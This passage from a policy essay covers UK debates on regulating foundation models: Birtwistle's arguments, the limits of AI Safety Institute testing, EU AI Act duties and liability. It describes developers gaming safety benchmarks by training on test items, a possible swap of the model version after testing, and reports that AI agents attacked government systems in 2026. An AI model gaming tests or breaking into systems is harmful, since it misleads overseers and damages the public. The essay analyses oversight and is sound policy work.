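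The institute's position on funding is less consistent. Stein and Dunlop wanted AI companies to pay mandatory fees, as drug companies do to the FDA, which gets about half its budget that way. They thought this would protect the regulator from political decisions. Yet in the same passage they report that overseers find more problems when they do not depend on industry for expertise or money. The AI Now Institute noted that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives them leverage. Some of Davies and Smakman's interviewees had the same worry about fees in Britain, where the MHRA gets most of its funding from industry.

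A levy on the whole sector, as in finance, would weaken the link between a company's payment and the decision about its product, but a handful of companies would probably still pay most of an AI levy. General taxation, which funds the Climate Change Committee, avoids this problem but leaves a regulator more exposed to spending cuts.

A regulator can also become dependent on an industry through the experts it relies on. Stein and Dunlop noted that the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help them sell opioids. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to such conflicts because so much of the expertise is inside the companies it would oversee. They pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which bars its experts from having financial interests in the industry and publishes their declarations of interests.

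### Would approval protect the largest developers?

Requiring approval could also strengthen the companies it is supposed to control. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and Stein and Dunlop accepted that the expense can produce monopolies and high prices. Davies and Smakman found that small drug developers commonly sell their intellectual property, and sometimes the whole business, to large companies that are better able to comply. AI is already a concentrated industry. A company like OpenAI could pay for audits that a start-up could not afford, and might welcome a rule that kept start-ups out.

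This objection is a particular problem for Birtwistle because his case begins with the danger that a flaw in one model will reach everyone who builds on it. If the cost of approval reduces the number of developers, more products will depend on each remaining model, and any flaw that the regulator misses will spread further.

Stein and Dunlop's main answer was to consider lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users and to have regulators help small companies comply. The European Medicines Agency has an office that does this and charges them lower fees. The approval rate for small and medium-sized applicants rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020. Stein and Dunlop also suggested faster routes for AI that showed clear promise, for example in scientific discovery.

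Help with compliance is useful, but the European figure covers only companies that got as far as applying. Davies and Smakman's findings on accelerated drug approval make faster routes look less attractive. Matching the requirements to the number of users makes more sense, since a flaw in a little-used model does less damage. But a model can become popular quickly. The regulator would then have to impose stricter requirements after release, when, as the AI Now Institute observed of the FDA, a regulator's ability to act drops significantly.

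Comparing approval to drug trials probably exaggerates its cost. The largest trials involve up to 3,000 volunteers and can last four years, whereas a developer can run the CV test on a computer. Training a leading model already takes enormous investment, so approval might add relatively little to the costs of the companies that build the most widely used ones. It would burden an academic laboratory or a small open-source developer much more. The case for approval is therefore much stronger if it covers only the most widely used models, but Stein and Dunlop left that choice to whoever designed the system.

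## February 2024 to late 2026: voluntary promises and the call for binding law

A few days after the Lords committee reported, the UK Government published its response to the white paper consultation and moved some way towards Birtwistle's position. In 2023 ministers had thought it premature to act specifically on foundation models. They now argued for "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies that build "highly capable general-purpose AI", their name for the most powerful foundation models. These companies would be responsible for the safety of their models, while existing regulators would continue to make rules for particular uses.

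But ministers would not legislate yet. They accepted that every country would eventually need laws on AI, once it understood the risks better. They argued that legislating too early could deprive the public of some of the technology's benefits and leave the UK unable to adapt quickly when new risks appeared. In the meantime, they would rely on voluntary measures. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers had promised to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. Ministers also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the UK's approach. Their support is weak evidence for the approach, since it gave these companies no new legal duties.

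Birtwistle replied on 7 February in a statement for the Ada Lovelace Institute, calling the approach "all eyes, no hands". He said ministers had equipped themselves to watch for AI risks, but not to prevent them or respond effectively afterwards. He compared the £10 million the government had announced to build up regulators' AI expertise with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger figure covers the whole cost of regulating those industries, while the £10 million was added to existing budgets. It was still a small sum, about £110,000 each if divided equally among more than 90 regulators.

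He also complained that the plan depended on the goodwill of companies like Microsoft, Google and Meta. He warned again that a law would take a long time to pass. He did not want ministers to wait until companies stopped cooperating, or until there was "a Post Office-style scandal". The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software.

### What a test of a model can show

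The new AI Safety Institute's main job came from the promises made at Bletchley. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described a better understanding of advanced AI as the first step, which would then inform regulation. The institute had no power to regulate, and it tested models that developers chose to show it.

Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that this arrangement was failing. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits the article to Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Birtwistle, so it is better evidence of Birtwistle's own views than most of the institute's research. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society.

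Both publications discuss two common kinds of test, benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, testers give a model a standard set of questions and score the answers. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to talk it into giving instructions for a crime. These methods can reveal a lot about a model's abilities, but they have three serious limits as evidence of safety.

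A developer can game the tests by training its model on them. Suppose a tester checks the biased model from the hiring example with 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the developer has trained the model on those pairs, the model may give both CVs in each pair the same score but still mark down other CVs with foreign-sounding names. *Under the radar?* compares this to seeing the exam paper in advance and suggests that regulators keep some of their tests secret.

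The result also applies only to the version tested. A recruitment firm might fine-tune the model on its own hiring records and undo whatever the developer had done to correct the bias. The developer might also change the model between testing and release. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle called this a possible "bait-and-switch", because the version in a product with billions of users might not be the one the AI Safety Institute had examined.

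The third limit is that a model's safety depends partly on how it is used. If a biased model scores job applicants' CVs, an employer who still reads every CV will do less damage than one who automatically rejects the lowest-scoring half, and no laboratory test of the model alone can measure that difference. *Safety first?* therefore asked the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators on tests of actual products.

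This last point supports the government's original argument that risk depends on use. But some faults do belong to the model, and tests can provide good evidence of them. A regulator could reasonably stop a release because of a bad test result, even though a good result proves little about safety.

The institute's own research makes compulsory approval look harder than its campaigning did. *Under the radar?* ranks exploring risks as the most viable official use of these tests in 2024, followed by investigating a particular model or company, with licensing or mandatory testing before release last. The study recommended more investment in the science of testing and expressed confidence that many of the problems could be overcome. Strait told ITPro, in *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, that policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on these tests alone.

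### Access by permission

The AI Safety Institute needed access to models as well as better tests. *Safety first?* cited press reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give the institute the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models. In remarks published by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models.

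Even when developers cooperated, testers usually had to send prompts through an API and could not examine the training data. They could see that a model gave a foreign-sounding applicant a low score, but might not be able to find out why.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and sector regulators powers to demand access to models, training data and documents, and to block the release of a model or product that seemed too unsafe. They thought testing would achieve little without the power to block a release, and compared such testing to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and nobody could refuse approval. They expected the new regime to cost more than £100 million a year.

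Access later improved, and by the end of 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Birtwistle complained that it had dropped references to algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. If he was right, the public body with the best access to new models would be less likely to look for the fault in the hiring example.

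In late 2026 the institute's access to new models still depends on the companies. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, praises the institute's expertise but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it a new model before release. Nor does it guarantee that a company will report an incident, or act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does. The MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no legal powers to see models, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and no power to stop a release.

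The government may be about to fill one of these gaps. In October 2026 ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This would be a real change from relying on goodwill, but it is less than Birtwistle and his co-authors wanted, because inspections would be discretionary and developers would not have to prove anything before releasing a model.

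### The bill that did not arrive

For a while after the 2024 election, a law on developers seemed close. Labour won on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, had earlier argued for a law that would make developers share their test results with the AI Safety Institute. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to place requirements on those companies, but it did not list an AI bill for the session.

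By October 2025 ministers had not opened a consultation on the bill. Birtwistle told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights of rumours that it would slip into the new year. He also expected the bill to be too narrow, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would not address ChatGPT or the products already built on existing models, and so would leave out most of the problem he had described in 2023.

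There was still no bill the following summer. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer said that ministers were legislating across the economy on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought they were afraid of impeding growth. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a place at Cabinet meetings, but no bill followed.

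### Birtwistle's evidence in October 2025

Birtwistle's diagnosis had hardly changed when he spoke to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025. According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he said that AI was regulated in the UK "only incidentally and not well", and that outside safety fields such as medicine very few rules applied to developing, fine-tuning, hosting or selling it. He described "managing risk upstream with those building the tech" as the major gap.

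Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, raised the government's argument of February 2024 when he asked Birtwistle whether it was better to regulate in uncertainty or to wait and risk acting too late. Birtwistle answered that the evidence about current risks was mature, citing two international scientific reports and two years of work by the AI Safety Institute. He accepted that people knew less about extreme risks, such as a threat to critical infrastructure. Uncertainty about extreme risks was a poor reason to delay rules on discrimination, which researchers had documented for years.

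He also argued that Parliament could legislate without writing a heavy rulebook, and gave three ways to do it:

- it could impose duties that the country would need in any case, such as transparency for the largest companies
- it could pass a framework law that creates the necessary institutions and lets them write the detailed standards later, as the Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving vehicles
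- it could give regulators the power to remove products from the UK market, and hold that power in reserve

In the hiring example, a transparency duty might require the developer to disclose whether it had ever tested for bias. A body created by a framework law could later decide what the test should be. A regulator could take the model off the market if the developer refused to fix it.

These measures are more modest than the approval gate in *Safe before sale* or the powers Birtwistle had sought in May 2024, since none requires a regulator's permission before release. He still included pre-market requirements in his closing recommendations, and seems to have been offering ministers a starting point. A framework law would address their worry that rules date quickly, though it would also leave many important decisions to regulators and ministers after Parliament passed it.

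The other witnesses agreed that the UK needed some regulation but were less sure what it should be. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, said that even technical specialists lacked a good measure of safety. She also mentioned a colleague's view that it is sometimes good to be second. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, preferred closely supervised sandboxes.

Birtwistle's other new argument was about public opinion. In a national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. According to Birtwistle, people said they wanted someone other than the developer to decide whether AI was safe, and wanted governments or regulators to be able to remove unsafe products. These views are closer to his own position than general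 support for more rules would be. The government's main objection to a law has since become that new models would reach Britain later, and the figures Birtwistle gave do not show how many people would still want a law in that case.

### What the EU already requires

Birtwistle also pointed the committee to the EU's AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

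The Act places further duties on the developers of the most powerful models because of the models' "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

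These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply, but Meta refused to sign.

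The EU has therefore put legal duties on developers without making them wait for approval. This weakens the claim that regulating foundation models must resemble the FDA's process for approving drugs. The EU's rules would not necessarily catch the biased hiring model, since the code concentrates on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act deals with recruitment software separately, on a later timetable. UK law gives a British employer no equivalent right to the developer's documentation. The employer may still benefit if the developer publishes the same documents everywhere, but that again depends on what the developer finds convenient.

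### Who answers for the harm

The Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted much of Birtwistle's case. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, concludes that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee thought responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, a principle the government had endorsed in 2023.

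The committee also went further than Birtwistle had asked, calling for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government's response was due by 14 November. It had still not appeared on 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the letter, ten campaigners and researchers urged the prime minister to introduce a bill with duties on everyone involved in making and using AI.

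AI agents are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as browsing websites and running code. During 2026, agents made by American companies attacked government systems in several countries, and one from OpenAI broke into an Australian public health system. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) asked Birtwistle who was responsible. He said that such attacks happen because people develop and deploy software, whatever they intended. OpenAI had done both. He called developers and deployers "the only actors capable of holding responsibility", since nobody else could have changed the outcome.

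James Arnott, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Breese that under English law an agent probably cannot be liable for, for example, fraud. That supports Birtwistle's view that a company must answer for what its agents do. The Australian case is easy, however, because one company was both developer and deployer. If a British bank's agent, built on OpenAI's model, broke into another company's computers, the law would still have to divide responsibility between the bank and OpenAI.

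### Why ministers will not promise a bill

At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, Narayan explained why he was not promising a bill. According to Breese, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

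John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in the UK risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not ban the training. The larger problem is that Narayan's argument concerns models built in Britain. Since 2023 Birtwistle has been concerned with models that companies build abroad and British organisations use, and a British copyright rule will not make an American developer test its models for bias.

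Since then ministers have put more weight on international agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants to agree on common safeguards during its 2027 G20 presidency, before introducing its own law.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that the UK might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had said that such tests should become normal. Officials similarly feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator.

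Reynolds's objection is better than Narayan's because it applies to models built abroad. The UK has nearly 70 million people, far fewer than the EU, and companies have sometimes withheld products even from that larger market. Meta did so with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. But most leading developers have accepted the EU's duties and still sell there, so the risk of companies withholding models from the UK would probably be small if it asked for the same documents and test results. The risk would be greater if the UK required approval before release and other large markets did not.

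The officials' fear also supports Birtwistle's February 2024 warning about relying on goodwill. Because the AI Security Institute's access is valuable and companies can withdraw it, they have influence over whether Britain regulates them. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.
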